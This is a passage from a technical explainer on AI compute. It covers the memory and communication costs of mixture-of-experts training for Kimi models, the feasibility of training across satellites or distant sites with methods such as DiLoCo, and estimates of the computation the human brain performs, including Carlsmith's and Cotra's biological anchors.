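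Developers often set the compute budget before choosing the model's size. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the Korean company SK Telecom had 512 B200 chips for about 70 days, or 860,000 chip-hours, for its A.X K2 model. The team converted that time into FLOP and then chose a design to fit.

### What the extra parameters cost

Adding experts improves a model with almost no extra computation. The Kimi Team tested this with small models that all used 8 experts per token but had different total numbers of experts. To reach the same prediction error, a model with 384 experts needed 1.69 times less computation than one with 64, and 1.15 times less than one with 256. Moonshot stopped at 384 for Kimi K2 because adding experts also makes the infrastructure more complicated. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time.

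**Memory.** During training, Kimi K2 takes 2 bytes to store each parameter and another 4 to accumulate its adjustment:

**1.04 × 10^12 × (2 + 4) bytes ≈ 6.2 terabytes**

A dense model with 32.6 billion parameters would need about 0.2 terabytes for the same purpose, although both models take the same FLOP per token. Moonshot spread the 6 terabytes over groups of 256 chips. With some further data, this filled about 30 of each chip's 80 gigabytes. The intermediate results needed for the backward pass did not fit in the rest, so Moonshot compressed some of them to 8 bits, moved others to the servers' ordinary memory, and discarded some to recalculate later. Recalculating takes chip time that the 6 FLOP rule does not include.

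Kimi K3's parameters alone take up 5.56 terabytes at 2 bytes each. About 70 chips could hold them in principle, but according to Wallstreetcn, the system must manage tens of terabytes in total during training.

**Communication.** The experts sit on different chips, so in nearly every layer the system must send each token's list of numbers to the chosen experts and collect their results. Kimi K2's lists have 7,168 numbers, and 60 of its 61 layers contain experts. If the numbers take 2 bytes each and every expert is on another chip, the traffic in the forward pass is:

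**7,168 × 2 bytes × 8 experts × 2 directions × 60 layers ≈ 14 megabytes per token**

Moonshot trained on 67 million tokens at a time, so each step could move more than 900 terabytes before the backward pass began. Each chip costs $2 an hour even while it waits for this data. Moonshot therefore had the chips calculate and communicate at the same time, and kept each exchange between experts within a group of 16 chips so that it took less time.

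Kimi K3 uses twice as many experts per token but first compresses each list to 3,584 numbers, so the traffic per layer stays about the same. Popular experts cause another delay because the other chips must wait for the ones that hold them to finish. Moonshot reserves space for spare copies of experts so that every chip gets an equal share of the work, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

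Memory and the links between chips remain problems after training. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes when stored at 4 bits per parameter, according to R&D World's *China’s Kimi K3 comes close to Fable benchmarks*. Eighteen chips with 80 gigabytes each could hold that, but Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 closely connected chips because the links between them affect its speed.

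**Reinforcement learning.** The costs in the tables stop at pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training text one token at a time, which keeps chips much less busy. Shen and colleagues' count of 10 FLOP per active parameter and token, combined with a utilization of 10%, from the middle of Denain and Wu's range, gives this cost for Kimi K3:

**10 × 104.2 × 10^9 × 10^12 ÷ (10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 2.9 million chip-hours ≈ $5.8 million per trillion tokens**

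That is nearly seven times the price of a trillion pre-training tokens. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how many tokens this stage used, but the company trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into a single model. DeepSeek similarly trained separate specialists for V4 before merging them.

Part of the cost of training goes to ordinary computers. Models learning to write software or use tools need sandboxes, which are isolated virtual machines where they can run code and see whether it works. Moonshot's system for Kimi K2 could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once, and Moonshot created 51.2 million while training and evaluating Kimi K3. A price per AI chip-hour doesn't include the cost of these sandboxes.

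## Could a frontier model be trained across satellites or distant sites?

Developers could probably train a frontier model across distant sites on the ground if fast fibre connected them. Training across satellites is much harder because today's laser links carry too little data for the usual method. Some methods need less communication, but the largest model trained over the internet with such a method used about a thousandth as much computation as Grok 4.

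### What chips exchange during training

Training proceeds in steps. In each step the model processes a batch of tokens, and the program computes a correction for every parameter, called a gradient. Developers combine several ways of dividing this work:

- In data parallelism, each group of chips has a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups then average their gradients, an operation called all-reduce, so that every copy makes the same adjustment.
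- In tensor parallelism, several chips share the multiplications within one layer. They must combine partial results in every layer, so they usually sit in the same rack.
- In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers, and each passes its results to the next. For a model as wide as Kimi K2, this takes about 14 kilobytes per token at each handover.
- In expert parallelism, different chips hold different experts, which for Kimi K2 could mean 14 megabytes of traffic per token.

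Data parallelism is the easiest to stretch over long distances because the copies communicate only once per step. Even so, the gradients of a trillion-parameter model are large. At 2 bytes each, one copy takes up 2 terabytes:

**10^12 × 2 bytes × 8 bits per byte = 1.6 × 10^13 bits**

Sending 2 terabytes takes 160 seconds over a 100 Gb/s Starlink laser link and 1.6 seconds over a 10 Tb/s link like those Google proposes. Receiving the average can take just as long.

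The computing is far quicker than the communication. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 67 million tokens per step. A gigawatt site working at 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s would process that many tokens in about 0.2 seconds when training a dense trillion-parameter model. With one Starlink link per copy of the model, the chips would be idle more than 99% of the time.

### Van Berkel's 8,000 satellites

Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites, assuming each satellite has the computing power of one rack. He considers linking each satellite by laser to four neighbours in a flat grid or to six in a 20 × 20 × 20 cube. Extra links join opposite edges. On the ground, layers of switches provide many paths between any two racks.

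His main measure is bisection bandwidth, the traffic that can cross between two halves of a network each second.

| | Racks on the ground | Flat grid of satellites | Cube of satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links per rack or satellite | 72 | 4 | 6 |
| Speed of each link | 800 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s |
| Bisection bandwidth | 28,800 TB/s | 2.25 TB/s | 10 TB/s |
| Delay across the network | 4 µs | 1,800 µs | 600 µs |

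He then estimates how much computing each byte of traffic supports. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter and token, and he allows 12 bytes of traffic per parameter. With a million tokens per step, that comes to 500,000 FLOP per byte. For the cube:

**10 × 10^12 bytes/s × 500,000 FLOP per byte = 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s**

The ground site achieves 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, so training would be 400 times slower on the cube and about 1,800 times slower on the flat grid. Van Berkel calls the model crude and puts the increase in cost at roughly "100+ times".

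The result depends heavily on two assumptions. He assumes a million tokens per step, which is very little for a site of this size, at 125 tokens per rack. He also uses Starlink's present link speed for the main result, though he considers faster links separately. The table applies his method to other values.

| Tokens per step | Link speed | Slowdown, flat grid | Slowdown, cube |
|---|---|---|---|
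| 1 million | 100 Gb/s | 1,800 times | 400 times |
| 1 million | 10 Tb/s | 18 times | 4 times |
| 67 million | 100 Gb/s | 27 times | 6 times |
| 67 million | 10 Tb/s | None | None |

These figures are too favourable in one respect, because bisection bandwidth ignores the limit on each satellite's own connection. Van Berkel assumes that every satellite holds a full copy of the model, so each must receive at least 2 terabytes per step. That takes 27 seconds over six 100 Gb/s links and 0.28 seconds over a ground rack's 72 links. The satellite is therefore about 100 times slower, close to his rough estimate. Six 10 Tb/s links would make it as fast as the rack. (In practice, developers often spread each copy over several racks, which reduces the gradients each one exchanges but adds other traffic between them.)

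Even with faster links, the satellites would have to aim 32,000 to 48,000 laser beams and route traffic around any that failed. Bigger satellites would not help the network much, because if each did eight times as much computing, the cube would shrink to 10 × 10 × 10 and only a quarter as many links would cross its middle. Van Berkel suggests using some satellites purely as switches, to imitate the network on the ground. He concludes that cost-effective frontier training in orbit is not credible within two to three years, and that even ten years looks optimistic.

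### Why Google's satellites would fly so close together

Starlink's lasers work at up to about 5,400 km. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues want to use the faster transceivers found in data centres instead, sending 24 colours of light through one telescope at 400 Gb/s each, or 9.6 Tb/s in total. These transceivers need about 0.24 milliwatts of received light. Over 5,000 km, a 5-watt beam spreads to a radius of at least 95 metres, and a 10 cm telescope collects at most 0.0016 milliwatts.

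Enough light would arrive for a 10 Tb/s link at about 300 km, so that rate alone does not require satellites to fly within a kilometre of each other. Flying closer lets one pair of telescopes carry several separate beams. At 1.25 km, Google could divide the 10 cm aperture into four smaller telescopes, for about 38 Tb/s. At 320 metres, it could use sixteen, for about 150 Tb/s. In the laboratory, Google reached 800 Gb/s, a twelfth of what a single full beam would carry.

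Undetected radiation errors matter more in training than in inference because all-reduce can pass a wrong gradient to every copy of the model in the same step. The copies remain identical, so comparing them would not reveal the error. Most errors would probably be too small to matter, but flipping a single bit can make a number enormous. Developers can reject abnormal gradients or return to a saved version of the model, though nobody has shown how well this works at orbital error rates.

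### Distant sites connected by fibre

On the ground, developers can keep the usual method and buy faster connections. Google's first Gemini model was trained across several sites, with one copy of the model on each group of 4,096 chips, according to the computing engineer Glenn Lockwood. NVIDIA has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

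Epoch AI's study works through a much larger case, a 10 GW run divided among 23 sites in the eastern United States. The model has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in about 100 days. Fibre in a 4,800 km network connects neighbouring sites at 6 petabits per second, 600 times the speed of a 10 Tb/s laser link. Each exchange then takes:

**(72 × 10^12 × 16 bits) ÷ (6 × 10^15 bits/s) + 0.024 s of travel time ≈ 0.22 s**

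Each training step takes nearly 5 seconds to compute, so the exchange would slow training by at most 5%. The network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

Epoch AI's weakest assumption is a batch size of 1.1 billion tokens per step, which it extrapolated from smaller experiments. The largest batch for DeepSeek-V3 was 63 million tokens. At that size, each step would take less than 0.3 seconds of computing, and the same exchange could lengthen training by as much as 80%. Developers could reduce this delay by buying more fibre or by computing and communicating at the same time.

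Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres, according to Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Companies still prefer single large campuses because they are simpler to operate. Epoch AI expects companies to split a training run between sites mainly when they cannot get enough power in one place.

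### DiLoCo: many steps between exchanges

Where fast links are unavailable, developers can exchange data less often. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, gives each site a copy of the model and its own share of the text. Each site trains alone for a set number of steps, then reports how far its parameters have moved:

**combined update = average over all sites of (parameters at the last exchange − parameters now)**

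An "outer" training procedure applies this update with momentum, which carries forward part of the previous updates. All sites then continue from the result. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that sites can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with little loss of quality, which cuts traffic 500-fold. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces while training continues. Sending 4 bits per parameter instead of 32 reduces traffic further.

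The loss grows with the number of sites. Training across eight sites instead of one has about the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. Extrapolating to 10,000 sites suggests they would need six times as much computation as a single site to get the same result, though nobody has tested that many.

DiLoCo still makes every site wait for the slowest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central program collects one piece of the model at a time from whichever sites are ready, and a site that has failed catches up later. In their main test, they trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and simulated the failures they would see with 1.2 million chips if each broke down once a year on average. Eight separate groups of chips did useful work 88% of the time, against 58%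 for ordinary training that drops failed chips and carries on. The models averaged 69.8% and 69.7% on text tests.

Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88% with 27% instead of 58%. The lower figure is for ordinary training that cannot continue without the failed chips, so the comparison makes the new method's advantage look larger. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over connections of only 2 to 5 Gb/s. In simulations with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 Gb/s, while ordinary training needed 198 Gb/s.

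The quality comparisons stop at 9 billion parameters, and some of the detailed results vary a lot. After further training, the 5-billion-parameter DiLoCo model scored lower than the ordinary model on a knowledge test (18.6% against 21.4%) but higher on a mathematics test (35.4% against 23.8%). These results are weak evidence that DiLoCo lowers quality, but they do not rule it out for much larger models.

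### The largest models trained over slow links

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens using sites connected over the internet. The sites typically computed for 38 minutes and then exchanged data for 7, so they spent about 16% of the time waiting. Epoch AI estimates that the model was about as capable as a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained elsewhere with a similar amount of computation.

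The largest such model is *Covenant-72B*, with 72 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. According to Clark in *ImportAI 449*, about 20 participants contributed eight NVIDIA B200 chips each at any one time. Two Starmind satellites would carry roughly as many chips. The participants sent heavily compressed updates, and a scoring system determined whose were included. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

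A larger experiment trained a model with 107 billion parameters on 160 chips, but the researchers simulated a slow connection by limiting the network to 1 Gb/s. According to the company 0G, the DiLoCoX method processed text 357 times faster than ordinary training on the same network. After 4,000 steps, its prediction error was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for ordinary training. That is substantially worse for the same number of steps, and 4,000 steps are too few to show how a finished model would compare.

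Epoch AI doubts that training over the internet will reach the frontier this decade. It expects volunteers and small companies to be limited more by how many chips they can gather than by bandwidth. A company that owned thousands of satellites would already have the chips.

### What DiLoCo could do for satellites

Van Berkel saw no obvious alternative to all-reduce. DiLoCo still averages the copies of the model, but rarely enough to weaken his conclusion considerably. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact averaging across all participants with approximate mixing. In its experiments, the models learned about as well as with DiLoCo or slightly worse, and the chips spent more of their time computing.

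Suppose the 8,000 satellites flew in about 100 groups of 81, with Google's fast links inside each group and 100 Gb/s links between groups. At van Berkel's computing speed and 50% utilization, a group would take about 30 seconds to train a trillion-parameter model for 100 steps of a million tokens each. If all 81 satellites each sent part of the group's update, sending it would take 2 seconds and receiving the average would take about 2 more. If Epoch AI's pattern holds for 100 groups, the run would need about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary training, a much smaller penalty than van Berkel's hundredfold one.

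That calculation optimistically assumes that 10 Tb/s links work between moving satellites and that results from models of a few billion parameters hold for a trillion. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also argues that training software is designed for constant connections, while satellites often move in and out of contact. Flying satellites in close formation would avoid much of this problem within a group, and Decoupled DiLoCo could tolerate some interruptions between groups. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper cites Google's satellite plan as an example of the unreliable conditions that will make such methods necessary. Most existing research on training in orbit has had more modest aims. The survey *Satellite Intelligence* (2026) covers methods for training models jointly across satellites and ground stations despite limited power, memory and contact time.

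Inference is easier than training because one satellite can handle a request alone. A Starmind satellite would have 72 chips, more than the minimum of 64 that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues, 2026) found that two satellites up to 1,000 km apart could also share a request, with one reading it and the other writing the answer, because they exchange data only once. But if different satellites held the attention layers and the experts, they would have to exchange data in every layer for every token, so they would need to be within about a kilometre of each other.

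The same distinction makes reinforcement learning a promising use for satellites. Much of it is inference, and the copies of the model that write attempts at problems can be a few updates behind the one being trained. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train a 32-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-2, and writing the attempts took four times as much computation as learning from them. Satellites could write attempts and send back the text while a data centre on the ground updated the parameters. Sending a satellite 2 terabytes of new parameters would take 80 seconds at 200 Gb/s, a speed NASA demonstrated between orbit and the ground in 2023.

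### What has been trained in orbit

The tiny model that Starcloud trained on Shakespeare's works in orbit was nanoGPT, a teaching model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Starcloud does not appear to have published the model's size. The standard Shakespeare exercise uses 6 layers and a width of 384, which by Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives:

**12 × 6 × 384² ≈ 10.6 million parameters**

That is about a hundred-thousandth the size of a trillion-parameter model. The exercise uses an extract of about 1.1 million characters, according to Ropedia Academy's *nanoGPT*, and a data-centre chip can finish it in minutes. The demonstration had only one chip on board, so it could not test the exchange of gradients between chips.

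Starcloud's satellite could have trained a larger model. Its H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, according to IEEE Spectrum, which is enough for 6 to 7 billion parameters at van Berkel's figure of 12 bytes each. Training a model that size on 20 tokens per parameter would take the chip about five months at full power. No company appears to have trained a language model across two or more satellites. Google's two satellites, planned for 2027, could be the first to try it over a laser link.

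## How much computation does reasoning need, judging by the brain and by theory?

Nobody can directly measure the brain's computation in FLOP, so the speed needed to reproduce what it does has to be estimated. Published estimates range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, according to *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey by the research project AI Impacts. The most thorough estimate is near the lower end. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly the peak speed of one H100 chip, is more likely than not enough. Estimates for training such a system range from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP, depending on whether evolution counts as part of the training.

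### Moravec's retina

The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already programmed computers to do similar work. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection:

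**10^6 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second**

Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second. He predicted that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s, and his hardware forecast was good. A gaming card released in 2022 for about $1,600 peaks at 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

Scaling from the retina to the brain is much less reliable. Carlsmith cites anatomical figures that put the retina's volume at 0.4 cubic centimetres. The brain is then only about 3,750 times as large, and the estimate falls to about 4 × 10^12. Moravec writes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had earlier scaled by the number of neurons, the brain's signalling cells, and got 10^13. Scaling by synapses, the connections between neurons, gives 10^14 to 10^15.

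The retina also does more than detect edges and movement. For example, it adapts to changing light and anticipates where a moving object will be. Carlsmith calculated how much computation two recent neural networks use to predict the signals of the retina's output cells. They need roughly 10^7 to 10^8 FLOP/s per cell, compared with Moravec's 1,000 instructions per second, and scaling these figures up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. But predicting a cell's exact signals is harder than finding edges, and Carlsmith gives these figures little weight.

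Moravec checked his result against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. There is no independent evidence for that fraction, so the check shows only that the two numbers are compatible. Later chess programs needed far less computation. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament at grandmaster level on a mobile phone, searching about 20,000 positions a second, compared with about 200 million for Deep Blue.

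### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers, had suggested some of the arguments. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to a "mechanistic" method, which estimates the computation needed to reproduce the signals that brain cells send each other.

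When a neuron fires, an electrical pulse, or spike, travels along its fibre to its synapses. Each synapse then pushes the next neuron towards firing or away from it, with a strength called the synaptic weight. Carlsmith multiplies three quantities:

- The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
- Each receives 0.1 to 1 spike per second on average.
- Reproducing the effect of a spike takes 1 to 100 FLOP.

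**Low: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s**

**High: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s**

The firing rate is lower than in many older estimates, some of which assumed 100 spikes per second, a rate the brain does not have the energy to sustain. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and that 13 would use more than the whole body does.

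One FLOP per spike is enough if all that matters is adding the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's running total. Real signals also rise and fade over several milliseconds. Another researcher allows 40 FLOP for that, and Carlsmith's figure of 100 FLOP includes a margin above 40.

Neurons must also "decide" when to fire. The cost depends on how much detail the model includes, and Carlsmith multiplies each version by 10^11 neurons:

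| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit, as in artificial neural networks | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model, two equations that reproduce many firing patterns | About 10^4 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model of the currents through the cell membrane | About 10^6 | 10^17 |
| Deep network imitating a detailed simulation of one neuron | About 10^10 | 10^21 |

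He stops at the third row. Simpler models predict firing fairly well, and his impression is that many computational neuroscientists would consider Hodgkin–Huxley more than is needed. The last row comes from work by Beniaguev and colleagues in 2020 and is the best evidence for a much higher figure. However, it shows how much computation one imitation of a neuron uses, and another imitation may need less.

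The result depends most on the assumption that silent synapses need no computation. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. Carlsmith's allowance for learning, which changes the synaptic weights, also reaches 10^17 FLOP/s at the high end. He expects other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that spread between cells, to add little, mainly because neuroscientists treat them as secondary.

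### Checks from energy and communication

Landauer's limit on the energy of erasing information gives a ceiling. At body temperature, about 310 K, erasing a bit takes at least 3.0 × 10^-21 joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts:

**20 W ÷ 3.0 × 10^-21 J ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second**

Anders Sandberg published an estimate of about 2 × 10^22 bit erasures per second, but he used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, less than half the correct minimum. If reproducing each erasure takes no more than one FLOP, reproducing the brain's work takes less than about 10^22 FLOP/s.

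Real neurons are far from this limit. A 1998 study of the blowfly's eye, which Carlsmith cites, found that cells and synapses used 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy per bit. If human neurons are similar, the brain could process roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits per second on 20 watts. That is close to the range from counting spikes, though bits aren't equivalent to FLOPs and human neurons may differ from those in a fly's eye.

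AI Impacts took another approach, estimating how many signals pass between neurons each second and converting that rate to FLOP/s using the ratio of communication to FLOP/s in some large computers. The result was 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not vet these estimates, and they depend on the assumption that the brain balances communication and calculation as those computers do.

After weighing all four methods, Carlsmith gave a probability of less than 10% that matching the brain needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s. His probabilities are personal judgements. He is a philosopher by training, and he warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low figures. His estimates assume that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its arithmetic units busy.

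### Copying a brain and matching its abilities

Much higher figures come from research on brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain and simulating it closely enough for the copy to behave like the original. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated the computation for different levels of detail:

| What the simulation reproduces | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
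| Spikes of individual neurons | 10^18 |
| Electrical behaviour of parts of neurons | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of chemicals inside cells | 10^25 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

Participants in a 2007 workshop thought an emulation would most plausibly require one of the three middle levels. The figures are rough. Carlsmith points out that the 10^18 figure seems inconsistent with the method used elsewhere in the list, and the inputs he gives multiply to 10^19.

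An emulator has to preserve whatever makes one person's brain work as it does. Since nobody knows which details matter, it is safer to include more of them. An engineer who wants only the brain's abilities can use any method that gives good answers, much as a pocket calculator does sums without imitating a person.

Simulating a computer part by part can take far more computation than the computer itself performs. NVIDIA's V100 chip, for example, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who did not understand the chip might estimate that matching it takes one FLOP per transistor per cycle, or 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Carlsmith's estimate, which counts spikes and synapses, could be too high for the same reason. Recordings suggest that about ten variables can describe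 much of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons, which would allow much simpler models. But the estimate could also be too low, because a model that omits something essential will fail however much computation it gets.

Carlsmith compares his task to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough for such a bridge, but a better design might need far fewer. Leaving parts of the brain out of the estimate lowers it less than one might hope. The cerebellum holds about 80% of the brain's neurons, and some people born without one reportedly have only mild intellectual impairments, but it accounts for only about 10% of the brain's mass and less than 10% of its energy use.

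### One lifetime or a billion years

Carlsmith estimated only the computation needed to run such a system. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used the brain to estimate the computation needed to train one, in a 2020 report on "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She considered six reference points, which she called biological anchors, and two of them treat the brain's history as a training run.

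The lifetime anchor counts what a brain computes from birth to the age of 32, as Epoch AI explains in a guide to her report. That is about a billion seconds:

**10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP**

At Carlsmith's range of speeds, this comes to 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. The central figure is about a third of the estimate for Kimi K2's pre-training. Cotra expected engineers to need more computation, because human inventions are often less efficient than their natural counterparts. Her median for this anchor was about 10^28 FLOP, and she gave the anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast.

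The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons, about a billion years ago. Most of those animals were tiny, so Cotra assumed about 10^21 of them alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a small worm's:

**10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 s = 10^41 FLOP**

A billion years is closer to 3 × 10^16 seconds, but a factor of three hardly matters here. The total is 10^17 times the lifetime figure.

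The lifetime figure estimates the computation needed to learn once the brain's design has been supplied, since a child starts with a brain that can already learn. The evolution figure includes the computation needed to find that design by trial and error. It is probably far more than an engineer would need, because natural selection was not directed at reasoning and nearly all the computation went into keeping small animals alive. But it is not a strict upper limit. As Ahuja and Schmidt describe it in a 2023 review, the figure counts the computation done by animals. Anyone repeating evolution in a computer would also have to simulate the world the animals lived in.

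How much did evolution supply in advance? The genome limits the answer. It has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits:

**3 × 10^9 letters × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes**

The genome has less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each of the brain's synapses, which number at least 10^14. Moravec also concluded that genes cannot contain a wiring diagram of the adult brain, so experience must supply most of the detail. Genes can contain a compact plan for building the brain, along with rules for learning and a set of instincts. Such a plan can be powerful enough to let a foal stand within hours of birth.

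This weakens the objection that the lifetime figure leaves out most of the learning, but does not remove it, because even a short program can take an enormous search to find. The lifetime figure also leaves out culture, since children learn language and arithmetic from people who already know them. About 10^11 people have ever lived, so at 10^24 FLOP each, all human thought so far would total at most about 10^35 FLOP. Models trained on human writing get the results of that thought without repeating it.

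### Claims that much weaker hardware would do

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks a well-designed mind could run on far less hardware than estimates based on the brain suggest. Jacob Cannell, who disagrees, summarises the view in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* as a belief in "enormous room" for improvement in software and hardware. Yudkowsky has rarely given a number. Some discussions of his view cite a home computer from 1995, which could perform roughly 10^8 instructions per second, one ten-millionth of Carlsmith's 10^15. No published calculation appears to support that figure.

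Estimates of human memory provide a partial test of the claim. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986, from how fast people learn and forget, that an adult retains about 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. A 1995 computer could hold that on its hard disk but not in its working memory of 8 or 16 megabytes. Storage therefore does not rule out the claim, though the estimate covers what people can recall and recognise, and may miss skills such as seeing and moving.

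The brain's design probably leaves some room for improvement, because evolution had to build it from slow, unreliable cells, within tight limits on energy and volume, and could never start again with a new design. But Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, expected the brain's methods to be close to the most efficient possible for at least some tasks, and Cannell argues that brains are already reasonably efficient overall. Critics of Cannell's argument point out that chimpanzees cannot do science, even though their brains work on the same principles as human ones. However, chimpanzee brains are only about a third the size of human brains, so the comparison does not show whether the difference in ability comes from better design or more hardware.

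In his 2025 essay "Brain in a box in a basement", Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argues that the brain relies on a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered. He thinks a small team could turn it into very capable AI with modest hardware. In an earlier essay, he narrowed Carlsmith's count to 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses per second and concluded that 10^14 FLOP/s, which a single gaming card nearly reaches, was a very conservative upper bound for human-level AI.

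The card's main problem would be memory rather than calculation speed. A critic replied that only a few synapses, scattered through the brain, are active at any moment. To reproduce 10^14 synaptic events per second, the card would have to fetch at least 100 terabytes of weights per second at one byte each, but it can read only about one terabyte per second. Storing a byte for each of 10^14 synapses would also take 100 terabytes, about 4,000 times the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. Byrnes could still be right if the algorithm needs to store much less information than the brain's synapse count suggests, but nobody has seen that algorithm, and counting synapses cannot support the claim.

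Even a correct estimate of how much computation reasoning needs would not help anyone find the algorithm. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple 1970s chip, with complete access to its workings. They found interesting patterns but could not work out how the chip processed information.

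Some readers of Byrnes's essay doubted that such a valuable algorithm could have gone unnoticed for so long. People occasionally overlook simple ideas for decades, as they did with wheels on suitcases, but far more money and effort have gone into finding better learning algorithms than into improving suitcases.

### The dispute over biological anchors

Cotra's report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). It opens with an imaginary 1988 conversation in which Moravec predicts strong AI by about 2010.

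Yudkowsky's central argument is that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost useless for estimating how much the other needs. The amount AI needs depends on which algorithms people know at the time, and nobody can forecast that. He does suggest, with some embarrassment by Alexander's account, that Moravec's mistake was to ignore training, and that the right figure for training lies somewhere between a human childhood and evolution. On Cotra's numbers, that gap is about 17 orders of magnitude, which is far too wide for predicting a date.

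Defenders of the report answered that it was meant to set bounds: if AI becomes affordable by a certain date with methods like those of 2020, a better method can only bring the date forward. They also argued that any forecast needs some estimate of the resources required, and that critics who discard the anchors have nothing to replace them with. The first reply works for a date by which Cotra thought AI would very probably have arrived. It is a weaker defense of 2052, the date by which she gave AI even odds of arriving, because ignoring unknown better methods biases such an estimate towards being too late.

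In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing that larger training runs would drive the AI boom, but says that a forecast centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". One reason is that training methods improved faster than Cotra assumed. Cotra expected the computation needed for a given result to halve every two to three years, a four- to eightfold saving over six years. Epoch AI estimates that it falls to a third each year, which gives a saving of about 700-fold over the same period.

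Yudkowsky was therefore right that the forecast was too late. But he expected new paradigms to speed AI up, whereas most progress since 2020 has come from larger training runs and steady improvements to neural networks, much as Cotra's framework assumed.

### Why no theorem gives a useful minimum

Proving how much computation reasoning needs would require an exact definition of the task, and "general reasoning" has no agreed definition. Even for a precisely defined task, lower bounds on computation are very hard to prove. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that most functions of n bits need a circuit with about 2^n ÷ n logic gates, but his counting proof does not identify any of these functions. For specific functions, the best general lower bound proved so far is only about 3.1 gates per input bit.

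Suppose that bound applied to a reasoning problem 1,000 tokens long, with 17 bits per token:

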